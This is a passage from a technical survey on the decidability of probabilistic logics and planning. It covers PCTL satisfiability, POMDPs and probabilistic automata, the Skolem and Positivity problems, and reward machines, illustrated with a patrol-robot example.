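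The translation fails on a small example. Suppose the robot must go from the dock to the corridor, where it can choose A or B, and each choice succeeds with probability 1. A deterministic policy then reaches A from the corridor with probability 0 or 1. But the formula also has a model in which the dock leads to two copies of the corridor, each with probability 1/2. One copy leads to A and the other to B, so the robot reaches A with probability 1/2. This error is closely related to the loophole above, because splitting one successor into several can preserve every threshold but change the behaviour that follows.

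Later work did not treat the 2015 claim as a solution. In 2016, Chakraborty and Katoen themselves listed PCTL satisfiability as a long-standing open problem in *On the Satisfiability of Some Simple Probabilistic Logics*. Křetínský and Rotar (2018) still described it as open in *The Satisfiability Problem for Unbounded Fragments of Probabilistic CTL*. The 2015 conclusion turned out to be correct, but the 2025 proof uses a different argument.

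### Fragments that an algorithm can handle

Restricting the thresholds or the operators can make satisfiability decidable.

| Fragment | Satisfiability |
|---|---|
| thresholds 0 and 1 only (qualitative PCTL) | EXPTIME-complete, both over finite models and over all models |
| "next" with any threshold | PSPACE-complete |
| "next" and step-bounded "until" with any threshold (bounded PCTL) | in NEXPTIME |
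| one outermost G, with F and G inside, any lower thresholds | decidable over finite models |
| F and G with any thresholds, combined freely | undecidable over finite models, highly undecidable over all models |

Qualitative PCTL is close to CTL but not equivalent to it. For example, the robot can start in A, have a positive chance of staying there at each step, and still leave with probability 1. Replacing the probabilities with "on some path" and "on every path" makes these conditions contradictory, because the robot would stay in A forever on one path but have to leave on every path. The formula with only infinite models is also qualitative. The EXPTIME algorithm of Brázdil and colleagues handles it by producing a finite graph with some marked transitions. Unfolding the graph gives the infinite model, in which the marked transitions become ever more likely with distance from the start.

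Satisfiability is decidable for bounded PCTL because the truth of a formula depends only on a fixed number of steps. Chakraborty and Katoen showed that each satisfiable formula has a finite tree as a model. The step bounds determine the tree's depth, and no state needs more successors than the number of subformulas plus one. An algorithm can guess the tree and then test whether suitable probabilities exist. This puts the problem in NEXPTIME, the counterpart of NP in which certificates may be exponentially long, if step bounds are measured by their value. If they are measured by their number of digits, as in counting LTL, Chakraborty and Katoen prove only that the problem is EXPTIME-hard.

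The fourth row covers a common kind of rule set, a list of rules that must all hold at every reachable state. Such a list is equivalent to a single G=1 around the conjunction of the rules. Křetínský and Rotar proved that if such a formula has a finite model, it has one with no more states than the formula's length. They pick a set of states that the chain never leaves and keep one state for each "eventually" in the formula. These states, arranged in a cycle, satisfy every "eventually" with probability 1. For example, the formula G≥1/2 (F≥1/3 a ∧ F≥1/3 ¬a) needs only two alternating states.

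The shortcut works because it discards the steps before the chain settles down. Those steps matter when a formula also describes the initial state, as G≥1/2 ¬a ∧ F≥1/2 a does. This formula is satisfied only by a chain that reaches a with probability 1/2 and otherwise avoids it forever. The counter-machine formulas also depend on the early steps, since they describe a starting configuration and what follows from it.

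### Finding a policy for a PCTL goal

A planner must choose actions in a given MDP so that a formula holds. In 2004, Christel Baier and co-authors showed that this problem is NP-hard for PCTL goals. In 2006, Brázdil and co-authors proved that it is highly undecidable if the policy may depend on the whole history, even though the MDP is known exactly. The problem becomes decidable if the probability thresholds are restricted to 0 and 1.

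A single threshold around a whole LTL formula is much easier to handle. *Learning Probabilistic Temporal Logic Specifications for Stochastic Systems* (Roy, Pote et al., 2025) describes a robot that must fetch coffee and deliver it to an office with probability at least 0.9, although the floor near the coffee machine is slippery. The usual product of MDP and automaton gives the highest probability of success, which a planner can compare with 0.9. The robot must also avoid a decoration with probability at least 0.9. Kousha Etessami and co-authors showed in 2007 that linear programming on the product can find a policy that meets both requirements, even if the two compete.

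The product construction fails when thresholds occur inside the formula. An automaton for "always a" can read from the robot's location whether a is true, but whether F≥0.9 charger is true also depends on what the policy will do later. The same corridor may satisfy it on one visit and violate it on the next if the policy acts differently after each visit. A policy with unlimited memory can therefore simulate a counter machine, much as the probabilities did above. Exact comparison of probabilities also causes undecidability for probabilistic automata and for probabilistic hyperproperties, which relate several executions.

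The position of the threshold also changes what a rule permits. Suppose a random event at the start either puts the robot in a wing with a charger, with probability 0.9, or locks it in a wing without one. The robot can then satisfy "G F charger" with probability 0.9, so it meets a single outer threshold of 0.9, which allows a tenth of all runs to fail. It violates G=1 F≥0.9 charger, because the nested threshold must hold at every state the robot might reach, and the second wing offers no chance of charging.

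Planning for nested thresholds becomes a finite search if we limit the policy's memory. An MDP has only finitely many deterministic policies with, say, ten memory values. Each turns the MDP into a finite Markov chain, which a model checker can test in polynomial time. However, the number of policies grows exponentially, and a failed search does not rule out a policy with eleven memory values.

### Checking a rule set before deployment

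Křetínský and Rotar name consistency checking as a use for satisfiability algorithms. For example, an engineer might want to know, before building a robot, whether all the probabilistic rules in a list can hold at once. No tool can answer this correctly for every list of PCTL rules. Banning exact thresholds would not change this, because "at least 13/16" and "at most 13/16" together mean exactly 13/16.

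Bertrand, Fearnley and Schewe argue that practitioners need to know whether the rules have a model of limited size, rather than whether any model exists, since a model may be infinite or too large to implement. They search for a small model by passing the constraints to an SMT solver, a program that looks for values satisfying a set of logical and arithmetic conditions. Finding a model proves that the rules are consistent, and the model can serve as a first design. If the search finds no model with up to 50 states, the rules may still have one with 51.

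According to *LO6*, the outline of a doctoral project at RWTH Aachen University, finding a model of a given size with rational probabilities is NP-complete, but some formulas have only irrational models of that size. For example, ¬b ∧ F²=1/2 b requires b to be false at first and to come true within two steps with probability exactly 1/2. In a model with two states, the probability of staying in the first state for two steps must be 1/2, so the probability of staying for one step must be 1/√2, which is irrational. Adding a third state where b never comes true allows a rational model, in which the first step leads to each of the other two states with probability 1/2.

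Qualitative PCTL can settle some of the remaining cases. An engineer first rewrites the rules so that "not" applies only to propositions and every threshold is a lower limit. For example, "at most 0.1 for ever entering C" becomes "at least 0.9 for never entering C". Replacing every threshold strictly between 0 and 1 with "positive probability" then weakens the rules, so if the weakened rules are inconsistent, the originals are too. Replacing those thresholds with "probability 1" instead strengthens the rules, so if the strengthened rules have a model, the originals do too. Both tests take exponential time.

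For the owner's two charger rules, the weakened version requires a positive chance of reaching the charger from every reachable state, and a positive chance of never reaching it. The test finds no contradiction over all models, because the infinite chain with chances 1/4, 1/16, 1/64, … satisfies both weakened rules, but it correctly finds one over finite models. The finite test is the relevant one for a robot whose controller and surroundings have finitely many states. The test can't decide rule sets whose weakened version is consistent but whose strengthened version is not, so for those the engineer has to use the search for a model of limited size.

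## Planning with hidden states: probabilistic automata and POMDPs

Every policy so far could choose actions based on the robot's current position. If the position sensor breaks, planning becomes undecidable even for the simplest goal, reaching a target. No algorithm can determine, for every building, whether some plan reaches the target with probability above a given threshold. With a working sensor, linear programming solves the same problem in polynomial time.

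### A blind plan is a word

Suppose the robot in the patrol building starts in the corridor and has to send a signal while it is in room A. In the corridor, "left" takes it to A with probability 0.9 and otherwise leaves it where it is. Any move from A leads back to the corridor. With a sensor, the robot can go left until it reaches A and then signal, which succeeds with probability 1. Without a sensor, it has to fix the number of moves in advance. The probability aₙ that it is in A after n moves satisfies a₀ = 0 and aₙ₊₁ = 0.9(1 − aₙ), which gives 0.9, 0.09, 0.819, 0.163 and so on. The best plan is to move once and then signal, which fails with probability 0.1. A second move lowers the chance of being in A to 0.09, because a robot that has already arrived leaves again.

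A blind plan is therefore a sequence of actions, or a word whose letters are actions. The machine that assigns each such word its chance of success is a probabilistic finite automaton (PFA), which Michael Rabin introduced in 1963. A PFA has finitely many states, an initial distribution, a set of accepting states and, for every state and letter, a probability distribution over the next state. Let M_σ be the matrix of transition probabilities for the letter σ. The automaton accepts the word σ₁σ₂…σₙ with probability

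x · M_σ₁ · M_σ₂ ⋯ M_σₙ · y,

where the row vector x is the initial distribution and the column vector y has a 1 for each accepting state and a 0 for every other state. An MDP with a target set has the same ingredients. The only difference is that an MDP policy can react to the current state, while a word has to suit every state the robot might be in.

A partially observable MDP (POMDP) covers the cases in between. Each state produces an observation, and the policy may use only past observations and actions. The POMDP is an ordinary MDP if every state has its own observation, and the agent is blind if all states share one. A sensor that only distinguishes rooms from the corridor is enough for the signalling task, because the robot can go left until the sensor shows a room, which must be A.

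A policy can summarise its history as a belief, the probability distribution over states given everything observed so far. After two blind moves, the belief is 0.09 for A and 0.91 for the corridor. Treating beliefs as states turns a POMDP into a fully observable MDP with infinitely many states, so the standard method of finding end components and solving a linear program does not apply.

### Comparing counters by tossing coins

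Azaria Paz showed in 1971 that it is undecidable whether a PFA accepts some word with probability above a given threshold. One proof reduces from two-counter machines, using a coin-tossing test that Rūsiņš Freivalds devised around 1981. As in the PCTL proofs, probabilities take the place of counters.

Suppose a word contains a block of m letters a and, later, a block of n letters a. A finite automaton cannot store m, but it can toss coins as it reads and remember whether any came up tails. Two experiments are enough to compare the blocks:

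- In the *joint* experiment, it tosses one coin for every letter of both blocks. All of them come up heads with probability 2⁻⁽ᵐ⁺ⁿ⁾.
- In the *split* experiment, it picks one of the blocks at random and tosses two coins for every letter of that block. All of them come up heads with probability (4⁻ᵐ + 4⁻ⁿ)/2.

The average of the squares of two numbers is at least their product, with equality only if the numbers are equal. "All heads" is therefore more likely in the split experiment unless m = n. The automaton flips a fair coin to choose which experiment to run. It accepts if it runs the joint experiment and gets all heads, or if it runs the split experiment and gets at least one tail. Its probability of accepting is then ½ − ¼(2⁻ᵐ − 2⁻ⁿ)².

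| m | n | Joint, all heads | Split, all heads | Split ÷ joint | Acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 0.0156 | 0.0156 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.0078 | 0.0098 | 1.25 | 0.4990 |
| 3 | 5 | 0.0039 | 0.0083 | 2.125 | 0.4978 |
| 30 | 31 | 4.3 · 10⁻¹⁹ | 5.4 · 10⁻¹⁹ | 1.25 | 0.5 − 5 · 10⁻²⁰ |

A word can now record a machine's whole computation, listing for each step the current line and two blocks whose lengths are the counter values. Ordinary states check the order of the lines, the zero tests (an empty block means 0) and the final halt, and reject if anything is wrong. The automaton must also check that each block is as long as the previous one for the same counter, or one longer or shorter where the program increments or decrements that counter. It tests at most one such pair of blocks, tossing a coin at each pair to decide whether to test it or move on. If it reaches the end without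 testing any pair, it accepts with probability ½.

A correct record of a halting computation is therefore accepted with probability exactly ½, and every other word with a lower probability. So some word is accepted with probability at least ½ if and only if the machine halts. To replace "at least ½" with "more than" a threshold, we can add to each word's acceptance probability a tiny bonus that shrinks with the word's length, fast enough that it never makes up for an error.

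For planning, we only need to add a "stop" action that leads from accepting states to the goal and from all other states to a dead end. In 1999, Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon proved that it is undecidable whether some plan succeeds with more than a given probability, as are the corresponding questions about POMDPs with total, discounted or average rewards.

### Why a rough answer is also out of reach

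The differences in the last column of the table are very small, but the ratio in the column before it depends only on the difference between m and n, and repetition can amplify that ratio. Condon and Richard Lipton used this idea in 1989, and Madani, Hanks and Condon applied it to planning.

If each coin comes up heads with probability 1/1000 and two blocks have the wrong lengths, the split experiment is at least 500 times as likely as the joint one to give all heads. The plan now has to repeat the record many times, and during each repetition the automaton runs both experiments on every pair of blocks. If only one kind of experiment gives all heads on every pair, that kind wins the round. Most rounds have no winner, and the automaton goes on to the next. After ten rounds with a winner, it accepts if the joint experiment won at least once.

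If the machine halts, a plan can repeat the correct record. Each kind of experiment then wins half of the decided rounds, and with enough repetitions the acceptance probability comes as close as we like to 1 − 2⁻¹⁰, or about 0.999. If the machine never halts, every complete record contains an error. The joint experiment then wins at most one decided round in 501, so no plan has an acceptance probability above 0.02. An algorithm that estimated the best acceptance probability to within 0.4 would therefore decide the halting problem.

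Limiting the number of steps makes the problem decidable, since there are then only finitely many plans to compare. Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis showed in 1987 that planning for a POMDP is PSPACE-complete if the number of steps is at most the number of states. Discounting makes it possible to approximate the optimal value here too, but whether that value exceeds an exact threshold remains undecidable.

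### Infinite runs: "almost surely" and "with positive probability"

A probabilistic Büchi automaton, introduced by Christel Baier and Marcus Größer in 2005, reads an infinite word and moves between states at random. It accepts the word if its run visits accepting states infinitely often with positive probability or, in another version, with probability 1. Both conditions avoid thresholds such as ½, but only some of the resulting questions are decidable. The table shows the results for POMDPs. Baier, Nathalie Bertrand and Größer began this work in 2008, and Krishnendu Chatterjee, Laurent Doyen and Thomas Henzinger completed it in 2010.

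| Goal | Can a policy achieve it with probability 1? | Can a policy achieve it with positive probability? |
|---|---|---|
| never enter C | decidable | decidable |
| reach A | decidable | decidable |
| visit A infinitely often (Büchi) | decidable | undecidable |
| from some point on, stay in A (co-Büchi) | undecidable | decidable |
| any omega-regular goal | undecidable | undecidable |

In the decidable cases, an algorithm only has to track the set of states the robot might be in, while the undecidable cases depend on the exact probabilities. A building with k locations has at most 2ᵏ such sets, so the decidable cases take at most exponential time.

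Suppose going left in room A now leaves the robot there. If the robot is in A, "unload" delivers a parcel and returns the robot to the corridor. In the corridor, the same action jams the doors and ends the patrol. A blind robot that goes left k times before unloading has a 0.1ᵏ chance of jamming the doors. If it always goes left three times, each delivery succeeds with probability 0.999, but the probability of delivering forever is 0. If it goes left once before the first delivery, twice before the second and so on, the probability of delivering forever is 0.9 · 0.99 · 0.999 ⋯ ≈ 0.89. Before each unloading, the set of possible locations is the same under both plans, so an algorithm cannot use this set to determine which plan works.

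In this example, a blind policy with finite memory eventually repeats the same cycle of actions, so it delivers forever with probability 0. With unlimited memory, the robot can bring the probability arbitrarily close to 1 by starting with longer runs of "left". Restricting policies to finite memory can therefore change the answer, but it makes the question decidable. Chatterjee, Martin Chmelík and Mathieu Tracol proved in 2013 that the questions "with probability 1" and "with positive probability" are both EXPTIME-complete for all omega-regular goals if the policy must have finite memory.

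The same restriction does not help with thresholds between 0 and 1, because the counter-machine proof uses only finite plans, which need only finite memory. As with PCTL goals, fixing a *bound* on the memory of deterministic policies makes the search finite.

*Probabilistic Weighted Automata* (Chatterjee, Doyen and Henzinger, 2009) adds costs to this setting. In one example, sending a message over a channel costs 1 unit but fails in 10% of cases, while sending it over a more reliable channel costs 5. A word's value is the highest v that a run's value reaches with probability 1 or, in the other version, with positive probability. When a run's value is the lowest weight that recurs infinitely often, the paper left open whether an algorithm can decide if some word has a positive-probability value of at least v. The results in the table show that this is decidable. A run's value is at least v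 exactly when, from some point on, all its weights are at least v, which is a co-Büchi goal.

For discounted sums, the positive-probability version gives each word the same value as an ordinary nondeterministic automaton, because every finite prefix of a run has positive probability and a long enough prefix determines the sum to within a tiny error. It is therefore decidable whether some word has a high value, but deciding whether every word does is as hard as for nondeterministic automata, where the general case is open. Chatterjee and colleagues also left long-run averages open. In 2013 Chatterjee and Chmelík proved that it is undecidable whether a POMDP policy can achieve the highest possible average with probability 1, but that the problem is EXPTIME-complete for finite-memory policies.

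### Robots that cannot see one another

Hidden information also arises when each robot knows only its own position. In *Decentralized Planning Using Probabilistic Hyperproperties*, Pontiggia, Macák and colleagues (2025) consider two robots on a 4 × 4 grid that slip to the right of their chosen direction one time in ten. The robots cannot communicate, but both must reach the same cell, and a designated one must arrive first. A good policy for the other robot includes a detour to give its partner time, but skips the detour if a slip has already delayed the robot. Remembering whether it has slipped takes one bit of memory.

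A hyperproperty is a requirement that relates several runs. Pontiggia and colleagues express such requirements in the logic PHyperLTL. A PHyperLTL formula is true if there are one or more policies under which an LTL formula about several copies of an MDP holds with a given probability. They prove that model checking is undecidable even for formulas with only one probability constraint. Earlier proofs for two related logics needed nested probability operators or at least two constraints.

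The proof uses an MDP with two separate parts, a PFA and a deterministic automaton that reads the same letters. The formula requires a policy for each part such that, with at least the threshold probability, both policies always choose the same action and the PFA reaches an accepting state. The PFA's policy can see the PFA's state and would normally use it to choose actions. However, the deterministic automaton's policy never sees a random event, so its actions form a fixed word. Since the actions must match, the PFA's policy must follow the same word regardless of the state.

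A formula with one constraint and a separate policy for each agent can be translated into a decentralised MDP, in which several agents act in a shared environment. Infinite-horizon planning for decentralised MDPs is therefore undecidable even if every agent observes its own state perfectly. Previously, undecidability was known only for the case where agents might observe their own states imperfectly, which includes all POMDPs.

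In practice, a planner can limit each agent's memory. The tool by Pontiggia and colleagues first computes the best policy for a central controller that sees every agent. If this policy makes an agent act on information it doesn't have, the tool splits the problem into cases that rule out the conflict and tries again. This search always ends for memoryless policies. On a 19 × 11 grid where two robots had to meet, the best memoryless policies found within an hour succeeded with probability 0.29. One bit of memory per robot raised this to 0.56, close to the central controller's 0.57, so little room for improvement remained. An existing solver, Inf-JESP, reached 0.17 on this grid but did slightly better than the new tool on some others.

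### When only one action is left

If "left" is the only action, a blind plan is just a number of steps, and the PFA becomes a Markov chain. Whether the problem is decidable in this case has been an open question for almost a century.

In the original corridor, the chance of being in A after n steps is aₙ = (9/19)(1 − (−0.9)ⁿ), which satisfies the recurrence aₙ₊₂ = 0.1aₙ₊₁ + 0.9aₙ. The chance is never exactly ½. At even steps, it stays below 9/19, or about 0.474. At odd steps, it decreases steadily from 0.9 at step 1, reaching 0.501 at step 27 and 0.496 at step 29.

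For any Markov chain with transition matrix M, the chance of being in a given set of states after n steps is x·Mⁿ·y. By the Cayley–Hamilton theorem, these numbers form a linear recurrence sequence, in which each term is a fixed combination of a fixed number of earlier terms. The smallest number of earlier terms that suffices is the order of the sequence, and here it is at most the number of states. Subtracting a constant r gives another linear recurrence sequence, so questions about the chain become two classical problems:

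- The Skolem problem is to decide whether a given linear recurrence sequence contains a 0. For the chain, the question is whether the probability ever equals r.
- The Positivity problem is to decide whether all terms are at least 0. For the chain, the question is whether the probability never falls below r.

S. Akshay and co-authors showed in 2015 that these questions about Markov chains are no easier than the problems for sequences in general. The questions differ from the usual reachability question, which concerns the chance of *ever* visiting A and has a simple answer. In the corridor, that chance is 1.

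Most instances are easy in practice. If the chain's probabilities converge to a limit other than r, they stay away from r after a computable number of steps, and an algorithm can check the steps before that. The hard cases include those where the limit is exactly r and the answer depends on how the remaining difference oscillates. Difficulty also depends on how much of the distribution the question fixes. Bacik and Varonka (2026), in *On the Subspace Orbit Problem and the Simultaneous Skolem Problem*, treat the distribution as a point that the matrix moves at every step. Ravindran Kannan and Lipton proved in the 1980s that an algorithm can decide in polynomial time whether the point ever reaches a specific position. Deciding whether it ever lands on a given hyperplane, which fixes only one weighted sum of the probabilities, is equivalent to the Skolem problem.

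### A short recurrence

Bacik, Karimov and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of the Skolem and Positivity Problems for Linear Recurrence Sequences*, work through the example

uₙ₊₃ = 11uₙ₊₂ − 49uₙ₊₁ + 75uₙ, with u₀ = 26, u₁ = 128 and u₂ = 134.

The next two terms are −2848 and −28,294, so the answer to the Positivity problem is no. The Skolem problem can be settled using remainders modulo 3. The recurrence becomes uₙ₊₃ = 2uₙ₊₂ − uₙ₊₁, and the first three terms all leave remainder 2, so every later term does too and no term can be 0.

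This shortcut works partly by luck. Running the recurrence backwards gives u₋₁ = 0. Modulo any prime other than 3 and 5, the sequence is periodic in both directions, so the prime divides infinitely many later terms, although the terms themselves are not 0.

A more general method uses the closed form uₙ = 50·5ⁿ·cos(nθ) − 24·3ⁿ, where θ is the angle of the complex number 4 + 3i. A zero at n would require cos(nθ) = 0.48·(3/5)ⁿ, and the right side shrinks exponentially. A theorem by Alan Baker from the 1960s shows that the distance of cos(nθ) from 0 is at least a fixed power of 1/n, so the two sides can be equal only for n up to a computable bound. An algorithm can check the terms up to that bound one by one.

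Positivity is at least as hard as the Skolem problem. If the terms vₙ of a linear recurrence sequence are integers, then the numbers vₙ² − 1 also form a linear recurrence sequence, and vₙ² − 1 is negative exactly when vₙ = 0. An algorithm for Positivity could therefore decide whether any vₙ is zero.

### The Skolem problem in 2026

The Skolem problem is decidable for sequences of order at most 4. Work from the 1980s proved this for sequences of real numbers, and Bacik (2025), in *Completing the picture for the Skolem Problem on order-4 linear recurrence sequences*, proved it for the remaining complex sequences with algebraic terms. For rational sequences, a randomised algorithm takes polynomial time. The problem is open for order 5. As with the target discounted-sum problem, nobody has found a general algorithm or proved that none exists. Hagihara (2026), in *Positivity Proofs for Third-Order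 Holonomic Sequences via Differences Scaled by Rational Functions*, still described the question as open in November.

Baker's method stops working when too many terms of the closed form grow at the same rate. Bacik and colleagues give an example of order 6:

uₙ = 2(−4 + 7i)ⁿ + 2(−4 − 7i)ⁿ + 4(8 + i)ⁿ + 4(8 − i)ⁿ + n.

The four complex numbers all have absolute value √65, so their powers can nearly cancel. A 17-adic computer search took about 45 seconds to show that the sequence has no zero up to n = 10¹⁰⁰⁰. The search also implies that the sequence has at most one zero, but nobody knows whether it has one. Checking remainders cannot rule out a zero, because for every modulus m ≥ 2 infinitely many terms are divisible by m. If the coefficient 4 is replaced by 2, the sum of the complex terms becomes a product of two cosines, and Baker's method works again.

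Two sets of conjectures would each give an algorithm for a much larger class. The Skolem conjecture concerns simple sequences, whose closed form has constant coefficients. It states that if such a sequence has no zero in either direction, there is a modulus m such that no term is zero modulo m. An algorithm can then search for a zero and such a modulus in parallel. To exclude zeros at negative positions, it also relies on a conjecture about p-adic numbers, a family of number systems that includes the one based on 17. In *Twisted Rational Zeros and Local-Global Principles for Linear Recurrence Sequences*, Bacik (2026) points out that the algorithm needs the conjectures only to guarantee that it stops, and that any answer it gives is correct even if they are false.

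The second route covers all sequences and uses prime numbers. In *Conjectural Decidability of the Skolem Problem*, Luca, Ouaknine and Worrell (2026) define H as the largest of a sequence's order and the absolute values of its coefficients and starting terms. They call a zero "large" if its position is at or above the bound e^(e^(10·H·log H)). Any large zero would have an interval around it with unusually few "good" primes, a subset that contains almost all primes. The Cramér–Granville conjecture limits the gap after a prime p to a constant times (log p)². If the same limit holds for good primes, no sufficiently large instance has large zeros, except for sequences with infinitely many zeros, which known methods handle. An algorithm can then check every position below the bound.

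The Riemann hypothesis would not supply the missing step, because it limits prime gaps only to about √p·log p. The algorithm would also be unusable in practice, because even for the short recurrence above, where H is 134, the bound has about 10²⁸⁵⁰ digits. Unlike the search for a modulus, this method relies on its conjecture for correctness as well, because it would give a wrong answer if there were a zero beyond the bound.

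Some results hold without any conjecture but allow exceptions. Luca and colleagues prove that almost no whole number can be the position of a large zero in any sequence. Shirandami (2026), in *Pseudo-Effectivity in the Skolem-Mahler-Lech Theorem*, fixes the recurrence and limits the size of the coefficients in the closed form. At order 3, at most 24 essentially different sequences of this kind can have a zero beyond a small explicit position. For one recurrence of order 10, far outside the range of Baker's method, every sequence with small enough coefficients has at most 36 zeros from position 10 onwards.

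Bacik and colleagues report that Positivity is decidable for sequences up to order 5, and for simple sequences up to order 9. An algorithm for all sequences of order 6 would also make it possible to compute how closely fractions can approximate certain transcendental numbers, a computation that number theorists consider out of reach.

### MDP objectives that are as hard as Positivity

The Positivity problem also limits planning when the robot can observe the full state. In papers from 2020 and 2024, Jakob Piribauer and Baier proved that many common objectives are Positivity-hard for MDPs with integer weights, so an algorithm for any of them would also give one for the Positivity problem.

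| Objective to optimise | Example for the robot |
|---|---|
| probability that a running total never falls below 0 | the battery never runs out |
| probability that a counter reaches 0, or the expected time until it does | the queue of errands empties |
| probability that the final total meets a bound, and the related quantiles | the smallest energy budget that suffices with probability 0.95 |
| partial expectation | average reward, with runs that never reach the dock counted as 0 |
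| conditional expectation | average energy use among the runs that reach the dock |
| conditional value-at-risk | average energy use in the worst 5% of runs |
| long-run frequency of a temporal property | the share of moments from which the robot reaches B before it next charges |

The last row includes model checking for frequency LTL. On Markov chains, this is no harder than model checking for plain LTL, so the difficulty comes from the choice of actions.

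Each reduction builds an MDP in which the agent chooses between two actions, and the best choice depends on the total accumulated so far. The difference in value between the actions follows the given recurrence as the total grows. Always choosing one particular action is optimal exactly when no term of the sequence is negative. The value of this fixed policy is easy to calculate, so an algorithm that could determine whether another policy does better would decide Positivity.

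Several of these objectives become solvable if no weight is negative. For conditional expectations and conditional value-at-risk, for example, we can then compute a total weight beyond which the best action in each state no longer changes. A planner needs to remember the total only up to that point, which reduces the problem to a finite MDP and gives an exponential-time algorithm.

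## Compiling goals into reward machines

If the MDP is known, a planner can use the patrol formula directly by building the product of the MDP and an automaton for the formula. A reinforcement-learning agent does not know the transition probabilities, and standard learning algorithms take numerical rewards instead of formulas. The formula must therefore be translated into rewards so that the policies with the highest reward are also the ones most likely to satisfy it. These rewards have to depend on the past, because a visit to B completes a round only if the robot has been in A since its last round, and its current location does not show whether it has.

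### The patrol goal as a reward machine

A reward machine is a finite-state machine that reads labels and outputs rewards. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, define its simple form as a tuple (U, u₀, F, δᵤ, δᵣ):

- U is a finite set of states, and u₀ is the initial one;
- F is a set of terminal states, which is empty for tasks that never end;
- δᵤ gives the next state for each state and label;
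- δᵣ gives a number, the reward, for each state and label.

In the general form, δᵣ assigns each state a whole reward function, so the reward can also depend on the robot's exact location and action. The patrol goal needs only the simple form, with three states, none of them terminal. Each entry below gives the next state and the reward.

| State | Label contains c | Label contains a | Label contains b | Any other label |
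|---|---|---|---|---|
| waiting for A (initial) | failed, 0 | waiting for B, 0 | waiting for A, 0 | waiting for A, 0 |
| waiting for B | failed, 0 | waiting for B, 0 | waiting for A, 1 | waiting for B, 0 |
| failed | failed, 0 | failed, 0 | failed, 0 | failed, 0 |

If the robot visits A, B, B, A and B, it receives rewards of 0, 1, 0, 0 and 1. The Büchi automaton for the same goal had a fourth state, *round complete*, to mark success. The reward machine marks success with the reward on the transition, so *round complete* can be merged with *waiting for A*, which has the same outgoing transitions.

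### The size of the learner's table

In the corridor, the robot should go left if the machine is waiting for A and right if it is waiting for B. The learner therefore has to treat each pair of a location s and a machine state u as a separate state. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, keeps a table with an estimate q(s, u, a) of the future reward for each such pair and action a. When the action leads to s′ and u′ with reward r, the algorithm moves the estimate towards

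r + γ · max q(s′, u′, a′),

where γ is the discount factor and the maximum is over the next actions a′.

The patrol building has eight location-action pairs: two at the dock, three in the corridor and one in each room. With three machine states, the table has 24 entries. The door-code property needs a far larger machine, because determinisation can make an automaton doubly exponential in the length of the formula. For five-bit codes, the machine needs at least 2³² states, so the table for the same building would have over 34 billion entries. For six-bit codes, the table would have about 1.5 · 10²⁰ entries.

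A program can wait to create each entry until the robot reaches it, but this does not remove the problem. Q-learning is guaranteed to converge only if the robot tries every reachable combination again and again. Each new door code puts the machine in a state it has not been in before, and what the learner learns in one state does not carry over to the others.

The learner can offset part of this growth by using the machine's known structure. Toro Icarte and colleagues use each real step to update the table for every machine state. If "left" takes the robot from the corridor to A, the learner can work out what the machine would have done in each of its three states, so one movement gives three updates. Q-learning with these counterfactual experiences still converges to an optimal policy. With 2³² machine states, though, every step would require over four billion updates.

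A second method learns a small policy, such as "fetch coffee", for each transition of the machine, and a higher-level policy that chooses among them. It can learn quickly but may settle on a worse result. Toro Icarte and colleagues give the example of a robot that goes to the nearest coffee machine even though one further away is closer to the office where it must deliver the cup.

### Why discounted rewards distort an endless goal

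A reward machine can easily encode a goal with a deadline, such as "deliver the parcel within 20 steps". It counts the steps and outputs 1 at the end if the robot has delivered the parcel. Without discounting, the expected reward equals the probability of success. The goal G F a can't be checked at any particular step, because every finite history can still lead to success or failure. The machine therefore has to give rewards along the way, and the way an algorithm adds them up introduces preferences that are not in the formula.

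When the patrol machine has a discount factor γ, a robot in the corridor that is waiting for B can choose "right" or the shortcut. "Right" succeeds with probability 0.9 and is safe to repeat. The shortcut succeeds with probability 0.95 and otherwise leads to C. The value after reaching B is the same either way, so the choice depends on whether 0.9/(1 − 0.1γ) for "right", which accounts for the delay of repeated attempts, is greater than 0.95 for the shortcut. The shortcut is better when γ is below 10/19, or about 0.53. A robot that takes it in every round ends up in C with probability 1.

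A discount factor γ of 0.9 avoids this error in this building. But if "right" worked only once in a hundred attempts, γ would have to be above about 0.9995. The learner does not have the success rate in advance, so it cannot determine which factor is large enough.

Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021) proved in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* that no choice of rewards solves this problem, even for the goal of reaching a target once. They fixed the states, actions and labels of a small MDP and showed that, for every reward machine and discount factor, there are transition probabilities under which a policy that maximizes reward is suboptimal for the goal.

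The proof uses a choice between a door that leads straight to the target and a waiting room that may release the robot to the target at each step. Suppose the door always works and the waiting room never releases the robot. The door must then have the higher expected reward by some margin, and discounting makes rewards after some step t negligible compared with that margin. Now let the door fail very rarely, and let the waiting room release the robot with a probability so small that the robot is almost certainly still inside after t steps. The expected rewards hardly change, so the door's is still higher, even though only the waiting room now leads to the target with probability 1. The argument does not depend on the machine being finite, so unlimited memory would not help.

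Alur and colleagues also conclude that no translation of safety goals into discounted rewards can guarantee that a policy with a nearly optimal reward has a nearly optimal chance of staying safe. This holds even if the translation may modify the MDP, as long as each step of the modified MDP uses at most a fixed number of real steps. The reason is that a tiny change in the transition probabilities changes a discounted value only slightly, but it can turn a safe policy into one that fails with probability 1. This happens, for example, if a robot stays forever in a corridor that was perfectly safe but now carries a one-in-a-million risk per step.

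Some methods work around the first result with a parameter. In Hahn and co-authors (2019), each time the automaton accepts, the run has probability 1 − λ of ending with a prize, and the robot maximizes its chance of winning the prize. A run that accepts infinitely often wins with probability 1. Suppose the robot can choose a wing where it has probability 0.9 of patrolling forever, or another where it is certain to complete ten rounds before the door locks and ends the patrol. With λ = 0.5, the second wing offers a 99.9% chance of the prize, although the patrol is certain to fail there. The first wing offers the better chance only if λ is above 0.79, or above 0.9977 if the door locks after a thousand rounds.

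For every MDP, some value of λ is large enough, but it depends on the unknown probabilities. Bozkurt and co-authors (2020) use two discount factors instead, one for accepting states and one for the rest, and their guarantee has the same limitation. In the doctoral thesis *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, Shao (2025) calls methods of this type impractical, partly because it is unclear how to choose such parameters.

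### Translating goals into average reward

The long-run average gives no extra weight to early rewards, and it is enough for simple goals. To reward reaching A, a machine can output 1 at every step after the first visit. The average is then 1 if the robot ever reaches A and 0 otherwise, so the expected average equals the probability of reaching A. For "never enter C", the machine outputs 1 until the robot enters C and 0 from then on.

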